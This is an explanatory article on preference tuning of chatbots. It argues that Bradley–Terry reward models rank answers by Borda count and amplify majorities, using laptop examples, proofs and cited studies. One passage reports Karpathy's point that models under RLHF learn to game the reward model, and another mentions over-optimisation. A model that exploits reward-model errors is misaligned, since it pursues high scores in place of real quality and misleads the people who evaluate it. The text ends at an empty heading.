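# Preference tuning as averaging over annotators: why it stops improving and why personalised answers are hard to learn

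## Preference tuning and the claim that it averages

Preference tuning is the stage of a chatbot's training in which people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. It comes after the model has learned from a very large body of text and from written examples of good answers. Comparisons are useful for qualities that are hard to put into a rule, such as how much detail an answer needs or how warm it should sound. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT.

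The annotators who supply the comparisons are mostly paid contractors. The model's users are usually other people, and there are far more of them. One model therefore has to serve a large public based on a small group's choices, and researchers often describe what it learns from those choices as an average.

### From text predictor to chatbot

In pretraining, a developer trains a language model on trillions of words and word fragments to predict what comes next. The resulting model writes fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains how developers turn such a model into a chatbot, and its online version, the RLHF Book, opens with an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor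 of Florida, an executive order and a note about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which is the same model with further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

The first part of that further training is instruction tuning. The developer still trains the model to predict the next word, but now only on requests paired with good responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this step when they built OpenAI's InstructGPT. Most later models extend its training method.

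To collect comparisons, Ouyang and colleagues then asked about 40 hired contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so the 33,000 prompts in this step produced a great many comparisons. To save money, the team had most of them judged by just one contractor each. Where the team checked, annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The annotators had not written the customers' prompts and did not know the situations behind them, so they had to guess what the writers wanted.

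Lambert's chapter on preference data describes interfaces where annotators mark how strongly they prefer one answer, for instance on an eight-point scale. Developers then reduce the mark to a choice between the two answers, which discards the strength of the preference. The choice also shows only which answer the annotator preferred, so both answers may be wrong or both may be right.

### One number for each answer

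The developer next fits a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced so that it returns a single number for a prompt and an answer. The number has no meaning alone. It acquires one through the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how scores turn into choices. For a prompt x and two answers a and b:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, b) − r(x, a)))

P is the probability that an annotator chooses a, r is the reward and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A one-point lead for a raises it to about 73%, and a three-point lead to about 95%. Lambert's chapter on reward modelling points out that only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score would leave the probabilities unchanged.

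Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the developer computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. The loss is about 0.31 if the chosen answer scored one point higher than the other, and about 1.31 if it scored one point lower. In the second case, training makes a stronger adjustment to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the other's.

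The function r takes the prompt and the answer as inputs, and the formula has no term for the annotator. When two annotators choose differently between the same two answers, the reward model gets contradictory labels for identical input, but it can give each answer only one score.

### What the optimisation does with the number

In the last step the developer trains the language model, now called the policy, to produce answers that score well. The standard objective is to maximise

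E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy and y is its answer to a prompt x. E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, which is the average score over the training prompts and the policy's answers. π_ref is the reference model, normally the instruction-tuned model from which the policy starts. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability of giving answer y to prompt x. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The developer sets β, a positive number that determines how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. For example, if the reference model gives some answer once in a hundred tries and the policy gives it once in ten, the logarithm of the ratio is about 2.3. With β at 0.1, the objective then subtracts 0.23 points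 from the reward each time the policy gives that answer.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for penalising the policy when it moves away from the reference model. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

The same researchers proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which relies on the fact that the reward can be written in terms of the best policy for this objective. The reward r(x, y) equals β times the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the rewards for two answers to the same prompt are subtracted, so a developer can put the expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement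 learning. DPO is simpler to run and takes less compute, but it changes little about averaging, since it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and fits the same pool of choices.

The original method produced large gains. Annotators preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the pretrained model of the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report that the reinforcement-learning run used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Nobody in the debate about averaging disputes that this initial preference tuning was worthwhile.

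### Training on answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a test of correctness. The policy attempts a mathematics problem or writes code, a program checks the result, and the reward depends on whether it passes. Lambert's team coined the name in *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe that placed RLVR after instruction tuning and preference tuning. RLVR was then a small addition, with about 10,000 prompts compared with roughly a million preference pairs.

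The compute used for reinforcement learning has grown. DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that made the method popular in early 2025, took 147,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, about 5% of what its pretraining took, and developers have used more since. Preference tuning is still part of these newer recipes. R1's last stage combined checkable problems with general preference reward models to refine the result. In 2026, several developers instead train separate specialist models and then merge their skills into one, so InstructGPT's sequence is now more useful for teaching than for describing current practice.

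The two kinds of reward also overlap. For questions with no single correct answer, some developers have a second language model list what a good answer would contain and grade attempts against that list.

### The laptop argument

Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and the author of *Build a Large Language Model from Scratch*, compared RLVR with preference tuning on 31 January 2026 in episode 490 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, where Lambert was the other guest. According to the podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*, Raschka said that developers can keep spending on RLVR and still see a benefit, whereas preference tuning reaches a point where a bigger budget makes no sense.

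Raschka gave the example of relatives asking him which laptop to buy. They may care most about battery life and storage, while people in his line of work would put memory and computing power first, so the right recommendation depends on the buyer. In preference tuning, as he described it, developers ask annotators for the preferred answer and so are "trying to average somehow" across such differences. Once the model has learned the average preferred answer, he saw no reason to keep training on it, "because it's just a style." With RLVR, the developer can always move on to harder problems.

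Lambert agreed about the budget, but gave his own reason. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model trained with RLVR, with a plot showing that test scores rose by a roughly constant amount each time training compute was multiplied by a given factor. Other groups have since reproduced the pattern. RLHF, he said, has no such scaling law. Its best-known scaling study is about over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. A laboratory can run its best RLVR training for ten times as long and expect a better model, but Lambert thinks it can't expect the same from RLHF.

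He still saw a role for RLHF as the "finishing touch", which makes a model more useful by improving the organisation, style and tone of its answers, and he credited it with much of ChatGPT's original appeal. It can even help with mathematics, because an answer's layout is closely linked to its method. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that RLHF takes feedback from many people and "in a way" averages the model's behaviour, which he expected to make it hard for a model to write incisively.

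Raschka's reasoning has a gap. His reason for stopping is that only a style remains to be learned, but the laptop example concerns the substance of the advice. A buyer who needs memory and is recommended a laptop for its battery life gets the wrong laptop. Users also differ over style. Lambert observed that some people hate the bulleted lists chatbots produce, while others find them quick to read. Pooling preferences can override either kind of difference.

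### Three claims to test separately

Raschka was explaining an idea in conversation and cited no measurements for this part of it. What he said contains three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

1. Preference tuning aims at an average of what annotators prefer.
2. Improvement stops once the model has learned that average.
3. Averaging is the reason that chatbots fail to give people answers fitted to their own needs.

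Ouyang and colleagues, who built the method, support the claim that training aims at an average. They warned in 2022 that where annotators disagree, "aligning to the average labeler preference may not be desirable", and gave the example of text that mainly affects a minority group, whose members' views perhaps ought to weigh more. Lambert's chapter on the nature of preferences makes the related point that a reward model compresses many dimensions of quality into one scale. But "average" has several meanings, which can pick out three different laptops. It might mean the laptop that is middling in every respect, the one that gives buyers the highest mean satisfaction (mean utility), or the one that wins the largest share of comparisons against its rivals, which is close to what voting theorists call a Borda count.

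An average can also be a good guide when people mostly agree. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on, so much of what they learned evidently applied to the unseen group too. But all the annotators came through the same two hiring channels, so the result is weak evidence about people worldwide.

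Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gives a different explanation from Raschka's for why improvement stops. Karpathy wrote in August 2024, in a passage that Willison reposted on his blog, that RLHF cannot run for long because the model "quickly learns to respond in ways that game the reward model". If Raschka is right and the model has simply finished learning the average, extra training should be wasteful but harmless, and a better reward model would not help much. If Karpathy is right and the model is exploiting errors in the reward model, extra training should make the answers worse, and fresh comparisons or a more accurate reward model should allow further progress. Lambert's missing scaling law is consistent with both explanations.

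The claim that averaging makes personal answers hard to learn is the least secure of the three. A reward model scores each answer together with its prompt. If a buyer writes that the laptop is for compiling large programs, annotators can judge the answers with that in mind, and the average of their judgments may be exactly the advice the buyer needs. Averaging does harm when the prompt leaves out the buyer's need, but a human adviser would lack that information too. Raschka said that with his relatives he either explains the options or asks what they will use the machine for. A chatbot that recommends a laptop without asking may therefore lack information, or its training may have rewarded an immediate answer over a question. Combining annotators' choices differently would not by itself fix either problem. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues suggested another remedy, which was to train models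 that can be conditioned on the preferences of particular groups. They added that somebody would still have to decide whose preferences those should be.

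## What a reward model learns when annotators disagree

When annotators disagree, a Bradley–Terry reward model still gives each answer a single score. Under idealised conditions, these scores rank answers by Borda count, which is the average probability that an annotator prefers an answer to the other candidates. Preference tuning averages over annotators in this sense, so it can miss the answer with the highest mean utility, however much data the developer collects.

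### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for any information that affects annotators' choices but does not reach the reward model. The obvious example is the annotator's identity. If a developer merges data on which answer is more helpful with data on which is less harmful, the standard each annotator applied can also be hidden context. Other examples are a lapse of attention and the day of the week.

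In the formal model, a person in context z values answer a at u(a, z) and chooses whichever of two answers has the higher value. The training data show only p(a, b), the share of choices between a and b that go to a. This share can be the same whether annotators disagree with each other or each annotator's own choices vary. If 60% of annotators always choose the light laptop and 40% never do, the data look the same as if every annotator chose it 60% of the time.

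Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The prompt usually showed which standard applied, so the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B and tested them on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one. The reward model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

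The team also trained reward models that return a range of possible values for each answer instead of one score. A wide range suggests that annotators' choices depended on something missing from the input. In one version of the method, the visible text explained 53% of the variation in value for the combined data, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. Another version, which scored each answer by the bottom of its range, ranked the harmful answer higher in only 13.4% of pairs. It was 66.2% accurate on helpfulness, close to the ordinary combined model's 68.2%. The team created much of this conflict on purpose, so the figures show what effect hidden context can have but provide little evidence of how much of it ordinary datasets contain.

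### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The proof takes three steps, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give it in a similar form. Take one prompt with n candidate answers, and suppose annotators compare every pair equally often. Write σ(t) for 1/(1 + exp(−t)), so that the Bradley–Terry probability that a beats b is σ(r(a) − r(b)). With unlimited data, each pair adds this amount to the loss:

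−p(a, b) · log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(b, a) · log σ(r(b) − r(a))

**Step 1: differentiate.** The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), and p(b, a) equals 1 − p(a, b). The derivative of the pair's loss with respect to r(a) therefore simplifies to

σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a, b)

This is the probability of a win that the model predicts, minus the share of wins in the data.

**Step 2: set the derivative to zero.** The loss is convex, so it reaches its minimum where the derivative for every answer is zero. Adding up over all the rivals b of answer a gives

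Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b)

Dividing both sides by n − 1 turns the right-hand side into the Borda count of a and the left-hand side into the average win rate that the model predicts for a. The fitted model therefore matches every answer's average win rate exactly, even when no set of scores could match all the individual pairs.

**Step 3 uses monotonicity.** We add one half to both sides to represent comparing a with itself. Since σ(0) is one half, the left-hand side becomes F(r(a)), where F(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over all n answers c, including a. F is the same function for every answer, and it always increases with t. If a has a higher Borda count than b, then F(r(a)) is larger than F(r(b)), so r(a) is larger than r(b). The same reasoning works in reverse, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

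If an answer wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as its score rises, so no finite score minimises it. Developers can prevent this by adding a small penalty, λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that an answer's average win rate in the data then equals its predicted rate plus λ times its score. This sum also increases with the score, so the ranking still follows the Borda count.

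The equation in step 2 is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on calculating tournament results. Bradley and Terry found it independently in 1952, and so did Ford in 1957. Daniels and Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that the true probabilities came from a Bradley–Terry model. In 2009, Anderson and colleagues described the link to Borda's 18th-century voting rule in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan and colleagues then applied it to RLHF, where hidden context often makes the Bradley–Terry assumption false.

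### What the proof assumes

The proof requires unlimited data, so that p(a, b) is known for every pair, but real datasets are sparse. Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's judgment for most comparisons. Most possible pairs never receive a label, because a language model can word the same advice in countless ways.

The proof also assumes that each answer's score can be set independently. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, which lets it score answers that no annotator has compared. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that add up weighted features of an answer, and proves that such a model can rank b above a even when every annotator prefers a. Training fits one set of weights to all the comparisons, so if most of them depend on one feature, the best overall fit may get a unanimous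 pair wrong. A Borda count can't rank b above a when every annotator prefers a. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the result to richer kinds of reward model. These cases are constructed, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

Finally, the proof assumes a fixed set of candidate answers, each appearing with a fixed frequency. An answer's Borda count is an average over the other candidates, so it changes when they change.

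Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the result in a small simulation where the candidates were numbers between 0 and 1. For everyone, the utility of a number below 0.8 was the number itself. The utility of a number from 0.8 upwards was either twice the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin flip. A reward model trained on comparisons between the numbers closely followed the Borda count and departed from mean utility. The theorem also applies to DPO in the ideal case, because DPO minimises the same loss.

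### Three laptops

Raschka's example of laptop buyers shows what the rule does. Suppose a user asks only which laptop to buy, and a chatbot can recommend a light machine, a powerful machine or a compromise. Of the buyers, 60% mainly want a light machine and 40% mainly want a powerful one. The buyers are also the annotators, and each always chooses the machine they value more.

| Recommendation | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Borda count | Mean utility |
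|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | 0 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Powerful | 0 | 10 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Compromise | 7 | 7 | 0.5 | 7 |

The light machine beats each rival 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. The compromise beats the powerful machine 60% of the time and the light one 40% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.5. Solving the equations from the proof gives scores of about 0.27 for the light machine, 0 for the compromise and −0.27 for the powerful one. With these scores, the reward model predicts that the light machine beats the compromise 57% of the time and the powerful machine 63% of the time. The true rate is 60% in both cases, so each prediction is wrong but their average is correct.

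The reward model therefore scores the light machine highest, though it is worth nothing to 40% of buyers. Recommending the compromise to everyone would raise mean utility from 6 to 7, and giving each buyer the right machine would raise it to 10. A better way of pooling preferences could recover one of the four lost points, but only giving different buyers different answers could recover the other three.

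A developer who has only comparisons cannot reach even the first point. Suppose both groups valued the compromise at 2 instead of 7. Every buyer would still rank it second, so the comparisons and the reward model would stay the same. But the compromise's mean utility would now be 2, and the light machine would be the best single recommendation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that receives only such comparisons can always rank answers by mean utility. The problem remains even if annotators occasionally make mistakes. Procaccia and colleagues assume that each annotator chooses with Bradley–Terry randomness, and show that with just two annotators and two answers, any method's estimate of mean utility can still be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

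Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by mean utility when people's departures from the mean are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, under a mild further condition. Small differences of taste over two similar explanations might come close to meeting these conditions. The laptop example does not, because opinion is sharply split over two of the laptops and unanimous about the third.

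### In what sense it is an average

The compromise can win if opinion divides differently. Suppose that 40% of buyers rank the machines, from best to worst, as light, compromise, powerful; 35% rank them powerful, compromise, light; and 25% rank them compromise, light, powerful. The Borda counts are now 0.525 for the light machine, 0.35 for the powerful one and 0.625 for the compromise. The compromise wins although only a quarter of buyers rank it first. It also beats each rival in a direct vote, by 60% to 40% against the light machine and 65% to 35% against the powerful one.

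Another identity from Siththaranjan and colleagues explains both outcomes. An answer's Borda count equals the share of rival answers it beats in each person's ranking, averaged over everyone. In the first example, the compromise beats one of its two rivals in everyone's ranking, so its count is 0.5. The light machine beats both rivals for 60% of buyers and neither for the rest, so its count is 0.6. In the second example, the compromise beats both rivals for a quarter of buyers and one rival for the others, which raises its count to 0.625.

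Raschka's word "average" is therefore accurate if it refers to positions in people's rankings. The reward model does not average how much people value each answer. Training also does not blend the answers themselves, since a compromise can win only if it is already among the candidates. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda voting tends to favour widely acceptable answers over ones that people either love or hate, and that critics say this rewards blandness. But a bland answer does not always win. In the first laptop example, the favourite of a 60% majority beat a compromise that suited everybody fairly well.

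### When the minority has more at stake

The loss of information about value matters most when a minority badly needs something that the majority finds slightly annoying. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer answers about other things, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gets slightly better answers, while low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

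Suppose that 80% of the customers have high incomes and lose one point of utility when an answer mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant raises mean utility by 3.2 points, but an answer that does so wins only 20% of comparisons. More feedback from the same customers would only strengthen the reward model's tendency to score the answer with lower mean utility higher.

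Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that optimising for mean utility could also be dangerous, because it can cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences. A simpler remedy is for students to mention their family's income in the prompt, so the reward model can learn when the grant is relevant.

### Near-duplicate answers

Because the Borda count averages over rivals, adding an answer that nobody should choose can change the winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Three people rank them blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue. Between blue and red alone, blue wins by three votes to two. When green is added, red comes first with seven pairwise wins, against six for blue and two for green, even though nobody's preference between red and blue has changed.

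Everyone in this example ranks green directly below red, so green acts as an inferior copy of red and gives it five wins. The same thing can happen with laptops. If 60% of buyers prefer a light laptop to a powerful one, the light one wins. But if the choices also include a copy of the powerful laptop with a lid that everybody likes less, the original powerful laptop wins, with a Borda count of 0.7 against 0.6 for the light one and 0.2 for the copy.

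Training data are likely to contain near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers sample candidate answers from a language model, which often produces the same advice in slightly different words. The number of near-copies then depends on what the model tends to produce and how the developer filters its output, and has little to do with what people want.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward fitting is sensitive to such copies, even when annotators value a copy almost the same as the original. They also tested this with the prompt "Describe Paris", using GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and simulate three types of annotator with different preferences for food, art and romance. The reward model trained on the original dataset scored descriptions about romance highest on average. After the team added near-copies of some descriptions to the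 dataset, descriptions about art had the highest average score.

To fix this, Procaccia and colleagues give less weight to answers that resemble many others. Each answer's weight is the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other candidate, so an answer and its near-copy split roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone. With these weights, the scores for the three topics hardly changed when the copies were added. The developer still has to decide what makes two answers similar, and a poor measure could treat a real difference as a change of wording. Procaccia and colleagues caution that they built the Paris test to show the problem and did not measure how common it is. The damage may often be modest, since Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, find that the tuned model's average usefulness stays near the best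 possible if the candidates follow the same distribution as the starting model's answers.

### Taking majority labels first

Some developers collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Every p(a, b) then becomes 1 or 0. The proof still holds, but an answer's Borda count becomes the share of other answers it beats by majority vote. Ranking answers this way is called the Copeland rule.

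The rule guarantees that an answer which beats every rival by majority vote comes first, so blue wins the colour contest again. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training does not guarantee this, as experiments in *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) confirmed. The penalty for moving away from the reference model does not guarantee it either. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* proves that Borda-style RLHF still violates key principles of voting theory with the penalty in place.

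Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that ordinary training often follows the Copeland rule anyway, because if only one annotator judges each pair, every p(a, b) in the dataset is already 1 or 0. They suggest that this helps to explain why RLHF works well in practice. But the "majority" for each pair is then one person, who may disagree with most other people. A reward model also generalises across similar answers. If a dataset contains hundreds of differently worded recommendations for the light and powerful machines, with one label per pair, about 60% of those labels will favour the light machine. A reward model that treats the recommendations as equivalent will learn that 60% rate, which brings back the Borda count. Xiao and colleagues' result therefore applies best when answers are distinct enough for the reward model to treat each one separately.

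Majority labels also discard the size of the majority, so a 51% preference counts as much as a unanimous one. They would not help in either laptop example, where the winner already beats both rivals by majority vote. In the Pell Grant example, they would turn an 80% preference against mentioning the grant into a unanimous one.

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose a third of buyers rank three machines A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each machine wins one comparison and loses the other by the same margin, so the Copeland and Borda rules both produce a three-way tie.

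### Why annotators might misreport

Under Borda voting, people can sometimes get a better result by lying about their preferences. In the first laptop example, the 40% who want power end up with the light machine, which is worth nothing to them. If they all claim to prefer the compromise to the powerful machine, the compromise's Borda count rises from 0.5 to 0.7, ahead of the light machine's 0.6. They then get a machine worth 7 to them. This lie also raises mean utility across all buyers from 6 to 7.

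Misreporting can also backfire. In the second example, the compromise wins when everyone reports truthfully, but 40% of buyers prefer the light machine. If some of them, making up 25% of all buyers, falsely rank the compromise last, the light machine wins with a score of 0.525 against 0.5 for the compromise. If all of them do so, the powerful machine wins with 0.55, the result they wanted least.

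Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that two methods designed for annotators with different preferences can reward misreporting. With one of them, a single dishonest annotator can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about.

Preventing all such manipulation can also lower average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a method under which no annotator can ever gain by lying may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average utility, where k is the number of annotators. Their proof uses a classic voting theorem. In essence, a rule that never rewards lying must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, and either kind of rule can serve many voters badly. They propose a method that uses the median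 of annotators' estimated preferences and, under further assumptions, nearly removes the incentive to lie.

These are worst-case results for methods that keep each annotator's data separate, so they do not measure the risk in ordinary pooled training. A contractor who judges answers to a stranger's prompts also has little reason to lie. Customers have more reason to lie when a company trains on their feedback, because they will use the model they help train.

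## How training turns a small majority into one standard answer

When annotators are narrowly divided between two answers, the reward model gives both answers similar scores, which preserve some sign of the disagreement. Training the policy on those scores can then remove most of it. How much remains depends on β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and on how likely each answer was under the reference model.

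### From a score gap to a probability

For a single prompt, training maximises the sum, over all possible answers y, of

π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

If the policy can assign any probabilities it likes, the best one is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives the expression for the reward that DPO relies on, r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into

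β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the single best policy. DPO trains toward the same policy.

Z cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a to b, and the reward model has learned this rate exactly. The reward gap is then log(0.6/0.4) = log(1.5), or about 0.405. Training multiplies the odds of a by 1.5^(1/β), which is 1.5 when β is 1, about 7.6 when β is 0.2, and about 58 when β is 0.1. The table shows how often the trained policy gives answer a, depending on how often the reference model gave it.

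| β | Reference model gives a 10% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 60% | 93% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |

If a chatbot is equally likely to give either of two answers before preference tuning, and 60% of annotators prefer one of them, tuning can raise that answer's share to 98%. Halpern and colleagues point out that tuning amplifies small errors in the reward model in the same way.

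The three laptops from the previous section had scores of about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. If the reference model recommends each equally often and β is 0.1, the trained policy recommends the light machine about 93% of the time, the compromise 6% and the powerful machine 0.4%, even though 40% of buyers need power.

These figures describe the policy that training aims at. A real run may stop well before reaching it, and a real language model can't set each answer's probability independently.

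Developers often want training to magnify a majority. If 60% of annotators prefer a correct answer and the other 40% missed an error in the alternative, the chatbot should give the correct answer nearly every time. But training magnifies the majority just as strongly when the minority prefers a different answer because it has different needs.

Matching the annotators' proportions would not clearly help someone who asks once, either. If 60% of buyers want the light machine and 40% the powerful one, always recommending the light one suits 60% of them. Recommending the two at random in a 60:40 ratio suits only 52%, because the choice ignores what each buyer wants. Variety helps more when a user asks for several options or needs to know the proportions themselves. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant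 chain that is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish and needs to know how many customers want each.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues call a policy "preference matching" if it gives answers in the proportions that the reward model implies, so that a 60% preference produces a 60% share. The standard objective does this only if β is 1 and the reference model gives all answers equal probability, which real reference models don't do. As the table shows, no value of β produces 60% from all three starting points. A lower β weakens the reference model's influence but also magnifies the majority.

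In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, a minority preference has almost no effect on the policy. They attribute this to a reference model that already gives one answer almost no chance. With β at 1, an answer that starts a million times less likely than its rival needs a reward about 13.8 higher to become equally likely. Replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same family does not remove the problem.

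To check whether such lopsided starting points occur, the team sampled pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model often gave one answer in a pair nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The team suspects that length is partly the cause. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words and word fragments), so a longer answer usually has a far lower probability. This weakens the link to minority opinions, because one wording of some advice can be a million times likelier than another even if the advice itself has not become rare.

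The remedy that Xiao and colleagues propose is to replace the KL penalty with the term −log π(y|x), so that training maximises

E[r(x, y) − log π(y|x)]

The average of the new term is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The derivation above still works with β set to 1 and π_ref removed, so the best policy is proportional to exp(r), which is the matching policy. The team also proves that no other term works, apart from additions that do not affect the best policy.

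This first version broke the smaller model, OPT-1.3B. Its perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is, rose from about 7 to 2,344. Most strings of tokens are nonsense, and without a reference model nothing kept the policy from producing them. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the new term only to answers to which the reference model gave a high enough probability, and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

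They measured success by how far the policy's preferences between pairs of answers diverged from the reward model's. With β at 1, the revised method reduced this divergence by about 29% for Llama-2-7B, from 2.23 to 1.57, and by about 24% for OPT-1.3B. They also report a 41% reduction for OPT-1.3B, from 1.16 to 0.68, with β at 0.1. In that setting they first divided the rewards by β, which sharpened the target so that a 60% preference counted as 98%.

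The method had drawbacks. In the Llama-2-7B test with β at 1, average length rose from 108 to 254 tokens, and perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. Entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the new term was meant to encourage variety. The results show closer agreement with a reward model, but Xiao and colleagues did not test whether people with minority preferences got better answers.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* also argues that the KL penalty gives majority opinions too much weight. The penalty both rewards variety and keeps the policy close to the reference model, with a single β controlling both effects. The proposed method, Soft Preference Learning, weights these two effects separately. Models trained this way produced more varied text, represented a wider range of views in society, and were more accurate on hard problems that allow repeated attempts.

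### A liking for familiar text

Output can narrow even when annotators agree on the substance. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the narrowing to "typicality bias", annotators' tendency to prefer text that reads as familiar. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge easy-to-read text as truer and better.

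The paper models the reward as an answer's true value plus α · log π_ref(y|x), where α measures the strength of the bias. It uses a pretrained model's probabilities to measure how typical a text is. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

where r_true is the true value and ∝ means "is proportional to". Among equally good answers, the last factor is the same for all, so training simply raises the reference model's probabilities to a power greater than one. Suppose two jokes about coffee are equally funny and the reference model tells one of them 60% of the time. If α is four times β, the power is five, and the trained policy tells that joke 88% of the time. No annotator needs to think it the better joke.

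To test for the bias, *Verbalized Sampling* used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one pretrained model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, so some of this apparent bias may be a sound preference for better writing. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer, so they do not show how strongly training would sharpen the output.

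A different prompt can recover much of the lost variety. In the paper's example, a model told the same pun about being "mugged" each of the five times it was asked for a joke about coffee, but gave five different jokes when asked once for five with their probabilities. In tests on poems, stories and jokes, this kind of prompt made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request. The probabilities may not be essential. When people rated how different pairs of jokes were, from 1 to 4, direct requests scored 1.83, a plain request for several jokes scored 2.93, and one with probabilities scored 3.01. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities worked about as well as asking for all the answers, or slightly worse.

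### How similar the answers are

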